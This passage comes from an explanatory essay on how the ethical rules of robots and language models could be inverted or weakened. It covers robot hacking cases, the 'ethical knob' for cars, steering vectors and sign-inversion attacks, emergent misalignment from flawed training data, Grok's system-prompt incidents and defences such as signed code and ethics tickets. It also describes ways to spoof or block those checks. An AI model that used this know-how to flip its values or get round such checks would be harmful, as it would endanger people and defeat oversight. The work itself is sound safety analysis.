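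### Owners and engineers

The second route is through settings that people are supposed to be able to change. Vanderelst and Winfield imagine a robot whose ethical rules are stored in a readable text file, which a user or technician could edit to move the robot's behaviour outside what they call an "ethical envelope". Arkin's override similarly lets an operator reverse the governor's decision.

Factories already have robots with adjustable safety settings. Universal Robots makes mechanical arms that work next to people (collaborative robots, or cobots). According to the security company IOActive, whoever installs an arm sets limits on its force, speed and working area and protects them with a password. Universal Robots lists unauthorised changes to these settings as a potential hazard.

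Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues, in *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller*, sent a survey to 50 experts on industrial robots and received 20 answers. Of those who replied, about 30% found the default safety measures too limiting for some uses, 60% had needed to customise them, and 28% did not control who had access to the robot's controller. Employees were often not accountable for changes they made to its program. Twenty answers are too few to describe an industry, but they show that people change safety settings for ordinary reasons, such as getting a job done. If an ethical layer kept interrupting a robot's work, somebody would probably weaken it too. That would usually make the robot neglect people, which is a serious problem but a different one from inversion.

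Colledanchise gives two invented examples of deliberate misuse by people with legitimate access. In one, a repairer fixes a household robot's arm and also hides a device in its camera to steal credit card numbers. In the other, a nurse teaches a care robot to lift patients in a way that hurts them. Neither person changes an ethical rule. An ethical layer might even help against the nurse, if it could recognise pain and reject the movement. Insiders have also interfered with a language model's instructions. xAI blamed an unauthorised edit for one of the 2025 incidents involving its chatbot Grok.

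### A knob for self-driving cars

*The Ethical Knob* (2017), by Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor, proposes making a self-driving car's ethics setting deliberately adjustable. The setting would apply in unavoidable accidents, where the car can only determine who is put at risk. The passenger would set a knob in advance anywhere from altruist, which favours people outside the car, to egoist, which favours the people inside, with an impartial position in the middle. The manufacturer would have to make the car follow this choice, but the passenger would make it and bear much of the responsibility for it.

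One simple way to build such a knob is to have the car choose the manoeuvre with the lowest value of

w × (expected deaths inside the car) + (1 − w) × (expected deaths outside it)

where w is 0 for a complete altruist, 0.5 for an impartial passenger and 1 for a complete egoist. Suppose that swerving gives the only passenger a 20% chance of dying, while driving straight on gives each pedestrian ahead a 60% chance. With one pedestrian, the car swerves if w is below 0.75. With five, it swerves if w is below about 0.94.

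| Setting (w) | One pedestrian ahead | Five pedestrians ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 0, altruist | Swerves | Swerves |
| 0.5, impartial | Swerves | Swerves |
| 0.7 | Swerves | Swerves |
| 0.8 | Drives straight on | Swerves |
| 1, egoist | Drives straight on | Drives straight on |
| 7, typed by mistake for 0.7 | Drives straight on | Drives straight on |

A passenger who mistakenly set the knob to 0.8 instead of 0.7 would notice no difference in ordinary driving, and might learn of the mistake only after an accident. But no setting from 0 to 1 makes the car try to harm people. At worst, the car gives no weight to one group's safety, just as the competitive robot gives no weight to the player's.

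In the last row, a missing decimal point makes the weight for people outside the car 1 − 7 = −6, so the formula counts their deaths as a benefit. If the car's list of manoeuvres included driving onto the pavement, the car would leave an empty road to hit a pedestrian there, as long as doing so gave its passenger less than about a 51% chance of dying. A physical knob that stops at both ends would prevent this mistake, but if the setting is stored in a text file, the program that reads it would need a line of code to reject numbers outside the range.

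Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller, in *Autonomous Cars* (2017), argue against letting people choose their car's ethics setting. They expect personal settings to create a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone has a reason to make a choice that leaves everyone worse off. Suppose a selfish setting reduces the owner's risk by one unit but adds two units of risk shared among everyone else. Each owner gains by choosing it, whatever the others choose. If every owner chooses it, each saves one unit but takes on two from the others. Gogoll and Müller therefore want the state to require all cars to use the same setting, one that minimises total harm.

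A mandatory setting would also make tampering easier to detect, because an inspector could compare each car's setting with the official one and treat any difference as a fault. If personal settings were legal, an inspector who found a car set to egoist could not tell from the setting alone whether the owner had chosen it deliberately, the owner had selected it by mistake or a hacker had changed it. However, a mistake in the official setting would affect every car instead of just one. Making the setting mandatory also leaves open where it is stored. If the state could update it remotely, an intruder might be able to as well.

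### Intruders and the experiment's robots

SoftBank Robotics made the NAO robots in the shell game and Pepper, a larger humanoid that greets customers in shops. In *Hacking Robots Before Skynet*, IOActive researchers Cerrudo and Apa (2017) examined technology from six companies, including NAO and Pepper, and found nearly 50 weaknesses. They studied mainly software and did not have all of the physical robots. They also pooled their findings, so the total doesn't show how NAO compares with the others. Some important functions required no username or password, and most of the robots let attackers install software without permission. According to Fortune (2017), intruders could use NAO and Pepper to secretly record audio and video and send it elsewhere.

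Giaretta, De Donno and Dragoni (2018), in *Adding Salt to Pepper*, tested two Peppers that belonged to universities. They found that the robot obeyed correctly written commands from anyone who could reach it over the network. The designers had never included a check on who was sending commands, so this was a design flaw rather than a programming error. The commands gave access to Pepper's cameras, microphones and all of its moving parts. The researchers note that an intruder could make Pepper grab people or move abruptly towards them, although they did not try this on anyone. They could not say whether every Pepper on the market had the same flaws.

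Researchers at IOActive (2018) altered the files that control the NAO robot's behaviour and installed ransomware, a program that disables a machine until its owner pays. They say an infected robot could swear and move violently, among other things. IOActive had told SoftBank about the weaknesses in January 2017 and knew of no fix when it published the results in March 2018.

Pepper accepted commands from strangers, so an attacker could misuse it even without an ethical layer to alter. NAO has the same operating system, so the NAO robots in the shell game may have accepted such commands too. If so, an intruder on the laboratory's network could have blocked the player by walking the assistant robot onto the correct button, without knowing that an evaluation rule existed.

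### Humanoids sold in 2025 and 2026

Most recent findings concern Unitree, partly because researchers can afford its robots. Its competitors are not necessarily safer. In September 2025, Makris and Kevin Finisterre published a weakness that gave an attacker within wireless range complete control of two of the company's humanoid models and two of its robot dog models. A compromised robot could take over others nearby. IEEE Spectrum reports that Unitree stopped answering the researchers in July but announced, after they published the weakness, that it had completed most of the fixes. Police in Nottinghamshire were testing one of the affected models.

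That December, a team from the security company Darknavy took control of a G1 by radio without ever having had its password or physical access to it. Heise online's *39C3* reports that Unitree told the team it could fix this only in the next generation of hardware. The team put sales of the G1 at more than 50,000. Their abstract for the Chaos Computer Club's conference describes a flaw in Unitree's online service that let them take over any G1 connected to the internet.

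INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of software flaws, describes a flaw in the updates for all the models Unitree was then selling. Someone could alter an update and the robot would still accept it as genuine, though there was no publicly documented way to insert an altered update into the update process. This kind of access matters most for an ethical robot, because a changed evaluation rule could reach the robot inside an ordinary update.

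In August 2026 the researcher Olivier Laflamme published another way to take complete control of a G1 from nearby, after about three months of work. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) reports that a compromised G1 could pass the attack on to others, although Laflamme had tested this on only two robots in one room. According to Laflamme, an intruder with this access could, among other things, spy, tamper with the robot's perception and movement, and switch off collision detection on a machine that weighs about 40 kilograms. Unitree fixed the flaws in its online service within about two months and paid him $5,000. *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that when he published, no version of the robot's own software had been confirmed to fix the rest.

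All of these intruders were researchers showing what was possible. Mayoral-Vilches quotes a survey of humanoid security that had found no major, publicly documented attack on a humanoid by 2025. The findings therefore show that intruders could get in, but give little evidence of how many would want to or what they would do.

### Is an ethical robot "uniquely vulnerable"?

Vanderelst and Winfield accept that hackers can also attack robots without explicit ethics, but they think turning those robots into weapons is much harder. They argue that an explicitly ethical robot is "uniquely vulnerable" because its behaviour is concentrated in a small number of rules. Their experiment does not test this claim, since it had no intruder and no robot without an ethical layer for comparison.

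Universal Robots arms have no explicit ethics, but a single configuration file holds the limits that keep them from injuring people. In 2017 an IOActive researcher used the manufacturer's simulator with the robot's real control software to show that an intruder could change those limits remotely, disable the emergency stop and make the arm swing about wildly. Tech Edition's *Universal Robots flaw exposes industrial machines to remote hijacking* describes a new flaw in the company's software from 2026, with a severity score of 9.8 out of 10.

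Some ordinary navigation software also has something very like an evaluation rule. *Security Considerations in AI-Robotics* (Neupane, Mitra and colleagues, 2023) describes robots that plan short routes with costmaps, which assign a high penalty to places near obstacles. The robot then looks for a route with a low total penalty. Reversing the sign of the penalty would steer it towards the obstacles, some of which may be people. The same small edit could therefore invert a robot that nobody would call an explicit ethical agent.

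Someone with full control of a robot can also ignore its rules. In 2015, researchers remotely hacked a Jeep Cherokee while someone was driving it, using a weakness that let them control the steering and brakes. Neupane and colleagues report that Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. The Jeep had no ethics settings, but its weakness put a whole fleet at risk, as in Vanderelst and Winfield's worst case, where a hacker changes the ethics settings of a whole fleet of driverless cars.

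Still, Vanderelst and Winfield have a point that an ethical controller would help a hacker who had already broken in. A person who steers a hacked robot by hand has to watch through its cameras and decide whom to hit. Nobody can do this for 50,000 robots at once. A hacker who wanted all of them to act on their own would need a program that found people, predicted their movements and worked out what would hurt them. An ethical robot already has one, so the hacker would only have to add a minus sign and distribute the change.

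Darknavy's work on the G1 is the closest thing to a measurement of how hard it is to turn an ordinary robot into a weapon. After two weeks of intensive work, the team had altered the robot's movement software so that it threw hard punches at a dummy when it heard a codeword. Two weeks of expert work is far more than changing one line of code, but the difference gives Vanderelst and Winfield only limited support, because heise online's account suggests that most of the time went on getting past the protection around the software. A rule file behind the same protection would have been just as hard to reach. An ethical layer would have saved the team only the later work of producing the attack, and heise online gives no separate figure for that.

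Explicit ethics might also make harm harder to notice. People would see a wildly swinging arm at once, but a shell-game robot with a tiny negative weight on the player's outcome would seem harmless until the player was about to win. Subtle sabotage is possible without explicit ethics too, however. Quarta and colleagues suggest that an attacker could make a factory robot add tiny defects to its products, which could kill someone if the products were cars.

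A fair test would give two teams of hackers the same robot, one with an ethical layer and one without, and time how long each team took to make it pursue a moving dummy by itself. None of these security assessments did this. They show that intruders get into robots through weak passwords, missing checks and faulty online services, which have nothing to do with ethics. Once inside, intruders would probably find it easier to do targeted harm with an ethical robot than with an ordinary one, at least if the ethical robot could predict more about people than the shell-game robot could.

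### When the customer distrusts the developer

People can also disagree about who ought to control the settings, a case that Vanderelst and Winfield's three routes do not cover. The Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic disagreed over control of Anthropic's model, Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that it considers a danger to its systems.

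Anthropic challenged the designation, but a federal appeals court upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September 2026. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. In August, however, a federal court in California had considered a parallel designation under another law and found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech.

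The case concerns a language model rather than a robot's rule file, but it complicates the first of the three routes. Vanderelst and Winfield worry about a manufacturer that uses its access to harm people for profit. Here, Anthropic wanted to rule out uses it considered harmful, and the government objected to a private company having such influence over a military tool. The government's worry had some basis, because a supplier with enough access to correct a model's behaviour could also weaken the model at a critical moment. But shutting the developer out would still leave a risk of misuse, because the customer would control the settings and may be the one who wants to remove the limits.

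The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that the company filed its request on 13 October. The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

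## Whether trained values in language models can be inverted

A language model's values come from its training and from written instructions supplied with each request. Claude, the model at the centre of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, has no scoring formula that someone could invert by adding a minus sign. Robots increasingly rely on such models to interpret scenes and choose actions, so the models' values may come to affect a robot's conduct more than any scoring formula does. These values may also be reversible, because a broad trait such as honesty often corresponds to roughly one direction in the numbers inside a language model, and a program can push those numbers either way along it.

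### Constitutions for robots

In 2009, roboticists explained that they could not build Asimov's laws into a robot because the laws were in English, which nobody knew how to program. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, point out that language models have removed this obstacle. A designer can now write a robot's rules, called a constitution, in ordinary sentences and put them before every request to the model.

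The Google DeepMind group had AI models write most of its constitutions. An image generator added a hazard, such as a chainsaw on a table, to a picture of an ordinary room. A language model then proposed good and bad instructions for a robot in that room, along with rules against the bad ones. One rule forbids pointing a running chainsaw at any living being. The model also generated cases that a rule handled badly and rewrote the rule to cover them. For example, Asimov's first law might stop a robot surgeon from making a life-saving cut, so an amendment allows the robot to minimise harm instead.

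To compare constitutions, the group built a set of questions about images, hospital injury reports and ethical dilemmas. In one, a man is slicing carrots on a mandoline, and the instruction is to forget about the guard. Google's model Gemini 1.5 Pro judged whether each instruction violated the constitution, and the researchers counted how often its answer matched people's view of whether the instruction was undesirable. The scores therefore measure judgements about instructions, not a robot's movements.

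In one version of the test, which comes close to adding a minus sign, the researchers told the model that its common sense about good and bad was reversed but that it still had to follow its constitution strictly.

| Constitution | Length in characters | Agreement with people | Agreement with values reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% |
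| Short "good person" rule, amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% |
| 32 rules based on science fiction, amended twice | 12,545 | 85.8% | 78.9% |
| 128 rules based on images, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% |

If the model without a constitution had reversed every answer, its agreement would have fallen from 83.6% to 16.4%. Its actual score of 33.6% means that it reversed about three quarters of them, assuming right and wrong answers were equally likely to flip. The comparison is somewhat unfair to this model because its task was to classify instructions as undesirable or not, and the reversal directly affects that classification. With a constitution, the task was only to identify whether an instruction broke a rule.

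Longer constitutions tended to hold up better, probably because they were more specific. A robot can obey a rule against leaving a fenced area without any view of what is good, but to follow a rule about being a good person, it has to rely on the values that the researchers had reversed. Even specific rules need some interpretation. In a live demonstration, the model concluded that nobody should cut a banana, because its constitution protected fragile items.

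In this test, the researchers reversed the model's values and left the constitution intact. An intruder or a careless owner might instead reverse the constitution and leave the model's values intact. Sermanet and colleagues see it as an advantage that people can read a constitution and edit it for their own factory or hospital, but this also makes it an ethics setting like the text file that Vanderelst and Winfield worried about. A model that follows its constitution even when its own values are reversed would presumably follow a reversed constitution too.

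### The alignment paradox

West and Aydin (2024), in *The AI Alignment Paradox*, make an argument about language models that closely resembles Vanderelst and Winfield's about robots. Aligning a model means training it to act on its developers' goals and ethical principles. West and Aydin argue that a model can't learn what is good without also learning what is bad, and that the more cleanly it separates the two, the easier it may be for somebody to swap them without changing anything else it has learned. They call this swap a sign-inversion attack, and conclude that better-aligned models may be easier to misalign. *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, a 2023 online essay, had already proposed that training a chatbot to have a property makes the opposite property easier to bring out.

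Their clearest example concerns opinions about Vladimir Putin. Before a model answers, it turns the question into a long list of numbers, its internal state. According to West and Aydin, the states that lead to pro-Putin answers differ from those that lead to neutral answers by roughly the same amounts, whatever the question. This constant difference is a steering vector. Adding it to the internal state makes a neutral answer pro-Putin, and subtracting it makes the answer anti-Putin:

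new state = old state + λ × steering vector

Researchers usually calculate the vector by taking the model's average internal state for examples of a behaviour and subtracting the average for counterexamples. The number λ works much like a goal weight in a robot's evaluation rule. Its size sets how strongly the vector pushes the model, and its sign sets the direction.

Steering of this kind requires access to the model's internal state, which companies usually don't give to the public. There are other ways to bypass or weaken a model's safeguards. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) found that even retraining on harmless material can weaken them, though 50 or fewer safety examples were enough to restore them.

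West and Aydin sketch three examples but measure nothing themselves, though for one they cite other researchers' theoretical and experimental work. Their argument also assumes that a better-aligned model separates good from bad more cleanly. This may be false, because a model could learn the difference between heroes and villains from novels, without any alignment training.

### Whether cleaner separation makes steering easier

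Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested part of the argument on 36 behaviours in one version of Meta's Llama 2. Steering was more reliable when the internal states for a behaviour and its opposite were well separated along the steering vector. For many behaviours, though, the vector worked only on average, with little effect on some prompts and the wrong effect on others.

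Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the comparison to six models and 38 sets of questions. Their best measure of separation was

(distance between the two averages)² / (spread within the first group + spread within the second)

This measure had a correlation of 0.76 with how easily a model could be steered, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. The correlation was still 0.74 after adjusting for differences between the sets of questions.

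Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found no such relationship across 50 behaviours in a Llama 3.1 model (correlation −0.045). Different methods may explain the conflicting results. Bas and Novak measured the gap between the two groups' averages without dividing by the spread, so a wide gap would count as good separation even if the groups overlapped. They also graded free-form answers, while Bhattarai and Alhanai used multiple-choice questions.

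Steering made the model's free-form answers less coherent, which a multiple-choice test would not have shown. The average coherence score fell from about 88 out of 100 to 49, and the steered model often lost track of the question. In the shell game, by contrast, the robot moved and pointed as competently after the sign was changed as before. Bas and Novak also cite earlier findings that a model can be easier to steer one way than the other, and that some vectors have the reverse of the intended effect. Subtracting a steering vector therefore doesn't guarantee the opposite behaviour, unlike adding the minus sign in the shell game.

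Still, misaligned behaviours were among the easiest to produce by steering. Bas and Novak's vectors for traits such as deception and manipulation worked slightly better than instructing the model to show those traits, while their vectors for imitating public figures such as Marie Curie worked much worse than instructions.

On balance, these studies support the claim that clean separation makes a behaviour easier to steer. But none compared a model before and after alignment training, so they do not test whether that training produces the separation.

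### Bad code and bad advice

A model's values can also change when nobody is trying to change them. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, retrained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for computer code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. They then asked it about unrelated subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, the retrained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, and the original model never did. Training on the same kind of code did not have this effect when the requests said the flawed code was for a computer security class. The misalignment seems to have come from what the examples implied about the assistant, and not from the flawed code alone.

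In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI and found that training on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance also caused it. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice gave suggestions that included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. In mixtures of good and bad examples, the effect appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad.

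To find out what had changed inside the model, they used a tool that breaks its internal activity into separate features, each with its own direction. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked the thousand whose activity had risen most, then tested which ones affected misalignment. The feature with the strongest effect was most active on speech by morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding this feature's direction to the original GPT-4o's internal activity made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the retrained models' activity suppressed their misalignment.

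This is the closest counterpart in a language model to the sign in the shell game, because one direction could push the model either way. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learned many characters from its original training text, including bad ones. Training on bad advice then strengthened a bad character, because such a character is likely to give bad advice, and the model also took on the rest of that character's behaviour.

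Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four models with public weights. Steering a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and brought misaligned models back almost to normal. They also searched a million web documents for text that matched the features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

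### Whether alignment made the models easier to reverse

Wang and colleagues also ran an experiment that bears directly on the paradox, although they did not design it for that purpose. They repeated the training on a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the version with safety training. If alignment made a model easier to reverse, the version with safety training should have become more misaligned.

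They then tried reinforcement learning on two versions of another OpenAI model, o3-mini, one with safety training and one without. Each model wrote its own answers, and a grader rewarded the bad ones. This time the version without safety training became substantially more misaligned, the opposite of what the paradox predicts.

These results are modest evidence against the paradox. The experiment compared two versions each of two models, and this kind of safety training is only one part of alignment. The experiment also reversed the models by retraining them, while West and Aydin's clearest case concerns steering. A closer test would steer both versions of each model with equal strength and measure which changed more.

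If the bad characters come from the original training text, changing that text may help. In *From Model Training to Model Raising*, Aydin, Cyron, West and two colleagues (2025) propose that developers build values into a model from the start. A lesson on forestry, for instance, could come from a kind grandfather who also teaches care for the land. They expect that this would make knowledge, skills and values much harder to separate, but report no experiment. Mixing values into everything a model learns would also prevent engineers from inspecting those values separately, as they can with a separate ethical layer. Aydin and colleagues acknowledge that such a model also might not adapt easily to radically different purposes.

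### How stable the change is

Emergent misalignment may be less robust than these results suggest. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that it was broad but uneven, so a retrained model could answer some questions badly and others normally. A robot with an inverted evaluation rule is more predictable because the rule applies to every choice.

The misalignment may also be easy to undo. Wang and colleagues retrained their misaligned model on about 120 examples of secure code, after which only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Retraining on correct health advice worked almost as well, although the advice was unrelated to code.

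In the first experiments in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to remove misalignment almost at once, mainly because the good and bad examples differed in length. After the researchers made the lengths similar, they could misalign and realign the models repeatedly, so a successful repair does not make a model resistant to further bad training.

Steering a model during training can have the opposite of its intended effect. Persona vectors, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2025, are steering vectors for character traits. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that software can derive one from a plain description of a trait. Developers can use the vector to monitor the trait, or subtract it from a finished model's internal state to suppress the trait.

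Subtracting the vector during training is riskier. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), Drake and Eberstadt steered a model away from a bad persona throughout its retraining. Misalignment rose from about 24% to about 51%, whereas steering in a random direction lowered it.

Training probably had to strengthen the persona to overcome the steering, and the stronger persona remained when the steering stopped. For the same reason, researchers sometimes add the vector for an unwanted trait during training, so that training is less likely to build the trait into the model itself. A developer who confused the two procedures and steered a model away from harm during training could make it more harmful.

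### Whether good values spread

A little training might improve a model's conduct generally as well as worsen it. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from facing a dilemma. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories of AIs behaving well also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

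Jack Lindsey of Anthropic was less optimistic, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". He reported that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues also found that the most direct training carried over badly.

The experiments used different models, training material and tests, so they can't show whether bad values spread more readily than good ones. Lindsey's observation points to a more ordinary danger than inversion. If a model's good conduct depends on the context, it may behave badly in an unfamiliar one without anyone tampering with it.

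### Grok's instructions

An operator can change how a model behaves without retraining it by editing its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a user's message. Such edits caused problems several times in 2025 at Elon Musk's company xAI, which runs the chatbot Grok on the social network X. In February, according to PolitiFact, users discovered that someone had manipulated Grok's answers about who spreads misinformation so that it would not name Musk. Two more incidents followed in May and July.

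On 14 May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about other subjects. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) gives the example of a question about a baseball player's statistics. xAI said an employee had changed Grok's prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 that morning. Newsday (2025) reports that the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and that xAI said this violated its policies and core values.

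xAI already had a review process for changes to the prompt, but Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that the employee had got round it. The company reversed the change. As Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* describes, it also promised to publish its system prompts, add checks on employees' changes and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. xAI had blamed an unauthorised change for the February incident too.

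Less than two months later, on 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports xAI's explanation that a software update on the night of 7 July had accidentally restored some old instructions, which stayed in use for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot. The company blamed three of these instructions in particular: not to worry about offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone and context of a post, and to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging.

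None of these lines told Grok to praise Hitler. xAI said the lines had made Grok put engaging replies above its core values and reinforce any views already in a thread, including hate speech. If that is right, the mistake was more like giving one goal too much weight than reversing a goal. The May edit was more like adding a new rule that applied where it was irrelevant. xAI apologised for the July posts, removed the old code and said it had reorganised the whole system to prevent further abuse.

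xAI's explanation may be incomplete. PolitiFact reports that over the preceding holiday weekend the company had also changed Grok's public instructions, telling it to assume that the media's subjective viewpoints were biased and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. These instructions could have contributed to the posts, but outsiders could not test this because they could not rerun the system as it was on 8 July.

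According to The Decoder, New York Times reporters put 41 political questions to Grok using system prompts from different dates. With the May prompt, Grok declined to answer whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016. With the early July prompt, which included a request for politically incorrect answers, it took a position. The reporters changed only the written instructions, so a few sentences could noticeably alter the model's answers without any change to its training.

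xAI had to experiment repeatedly with its own instructions to find the passages responsible for the July posts. A programmer can see what a minus sign does to the shell-game robot by reading the formula, but someone who reviewed the line about keeping conversations engaging would have had little reason to expect it to lead to praise of Hitler.

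## What protections would stop

A dishonest manufacturer, a careless or malicious owner, and an intruder each reach a robot's ethical rules in a different way, so a protection that stops one may not stop the others. Vanderelst and Winfield discuss fixed settings, encryption and a check with a remote server. The other four protections in the table come from computer security, industrial safety and research on robot accidents.

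| Protection | Manufacturer | Owner or support engineer | Intruder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed settings | No | Yes | No |
| Encrypted rules | No | Yes, without the key | Only without full control of the robot |
| Check with a remote server | No | Yes | Until someone steals the keys or removes the check |
| Signed code checked at start-up | No | Yes | Only changes to stored software |
| Separate limits on force and speed | Partly | Partly | Partly |
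| Run-time check of the robot's choices | Only if an outsider supplies it | Yes | If the intruder can't reach the checker |
| Tamper-evident log | Afterwards, if an outsider holds it | Afterwards | Afterwards |

### Fixed settings

If a robot has no menu or file for changing its ethics, nobody can choose a bad setting by mistake. Vanderelst and Winfield consider this the best protection against owners and support engineers. It doesn't stop the manufacturer, who writes the rules, or an intruder who can replace the program. It can also make mistakes harder to correct, because if the rules are in read-only memory, a sign error stays there until the manufacturer replaces the part.

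Users may also have good reasons to want a choice of settings. Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, suggest that the user of a care robot might set how much privacy she wants or pick from a few presets, while the law might fix the settings of driverless cars. Presets keep most of the benefit of fixed settings, because the manufacturer can test each one and none has to contain a negative weight. But many people would probably never change the default preset, so a mistake in it would affect most of the robots.

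### Encryption and signatures

Encryption scrambles the rule file so that only someone with the key can read it, but it does not always stop others from changing the file. With some common methods, flipping a bit in the scrambled file flips the same bit in the decrypted file. In the standard code for text, a plus sign is 00101011 and a minus sign is 00101101, which differ in only two bits. If a file stored the player's weight as +1, an intruder who knew the position of the plus sign could turn it into a minus without the key.

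Modern encryption usually adds a code that reveals whether someone has changed the encrypted rules. But the robot needs the key to use the rules, so an intruder with full control of the robot can look for the key or change the rules after the robot decrypts them.

Encryption also hides the rules from people who ought to see them. Charisi and colleagues want regulators to be able to read a robot's ethics, perhaps in a standard "Ethics Markup Language", and add that the script would need protection from hackers. A digital signature is better suited to this because it leaves the text readable. The manufacturer computes a fingerprint of the software, a short number that changes if any part of the software does, and signs it with a private key. At start-up, a small program in unchangeable memory computes the fingerprint again and checks the signature with the matching public key. If the check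 fails, the robot does not run the software.

A signature check at start-up would have detected IOActive's changes to the NAO's behaviour files if the signature covered those files. It would miss later changes to the robot's working memory. It would also accept an old signed version with a known flaw, unless the robot blocked downgrades.

A signature protects only the computer that checks it. In the shell game, Vanderelst and Winfield controlled the robots over WiFi from a desktop computer. Someone could have added the minus sign on the desktop, and a start-up check on the NAO would not have detected it.

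### Two versions of the authentication server

Vanderelst and Winfield also propose that a robot connect to a secure server to authenticate its ethical rules. Winfield's 2016 post on Robohub adds that the server would issue a "cryptographic ethics ticket", which the robot would use to turn on its ethics functions. Neither the papers nor the post gives the steps, but a simple version would work like this:

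1. The robot sends the server a fingerprint of its rules.
2. The server compares it with the fingerprint of the approved version.
3. If they match, the server returns a signed ticket that expires after a set time.
4. The robot checks the signature and turns on its ethical layer.

In the 2016 preprint, Vanderelst and Winfield propose disabling the whole robot if the check fails. In the 2018 version, they propose disabling only the ethics and letting the robot keep running. They do not explain the change.

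In the shell game, the choice would hardly matter, because the assistant's only job is to help the player, and she would get no help either way. It matters much more when a robot has other work to do, as the table shows for a care robot and a vehicle.

| Situation | Failure disables the robot (2016) | Failure disables only the ethics (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Care robot is lifting a patient | Stops with her halfway out of bed | Finishes the lift |
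| Patient walks towards the stairs | Robot stands still and lets her go | Robot carries on with its work and lets her go |
| Vehicle is travelling at 100 km/h | Stops in traffic, or loses control if the steering fails too | Keeps driving, without its rule for unavoidable accidents |

At 100 km/h a vehicle covers about 28 metres a second, so shutting it down at once could cause the kind of accident the ethical rules were meant to prevent. The 2018 version is safer here, as long as the vehicle's ordinary controller still handles braking and obstacle avoidance. If the designers had moved those functions into the ethical layer, the vehicle would lose them too. For a care robot standing still with a nurse nearby, the 2016 version is probably better, because the nurse can see the robot has stopped and take over.

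An attacker can block the check without the keys or access to the code, for example by jamming the WiFi or overloading the server. Under the 2016 version, this lets the attacker stop the robot at a chosen moment. An attacker who brings down the server could stop every robot that depends on it and demand a ransom to restore service. Under the 2018 version, the attacker can remove the robot's protection while the robot appears to work normally, perhaps in the evening, when a patient is most confused and most likely to need help. An ordinary network fault would have the same effects.

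To make either version seek harm, an intruder would have to get altered rules past the check, not just block it. Vanderelst and Winfield accept that determined hackers might steal the keys. An intruder who already controlled the robot might not need them, because an altered program could send the fingerprint of the approved rules while running different ones. A separate security chip that computes the fingerprint itself would make this harder. If the check catches an altered rule, both versions prevent inversion, but the person loses the robot's protection.

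A better design would treat a moving robot differently from one at rest. It could require a valid ticket before each journey or lift. If the ticket expired partway through, the robot would keep its last approved rules, finish the movement or stop somewhere safe, and call a person. The drawback is that an intruder who changed the rules during a journey could use them until the next check.

### Limits on force and speed

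Some protections work whatever the robot's rules are. A separate controller with its own sensors can cut power to the motors when a robot moves too fast or pushes too hard. A moving robot's kinetic energy is half its mass times the square of its speed, so a 40-kilogram humanoid has 20 joules at 1 metre a second and 1.25 joules at 0.25 metres a second.

The limits have to be stored where the main software can't change them. IOActive could change the limits on Universal Robots arms remotely because those limits were in a configuration file. Even well-protected limits would not stop the aggressive robot in the shell game, which harms the player by pointing. They can't make a car harmless either, because a car has to travel at speeds that can kill. A strict limit on contact could also prevent a rescue like the one in the 2014 hole experiment, where the rule allowed a low-speed collision to keep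 the human from falling.

### Checking choices while the robot runs

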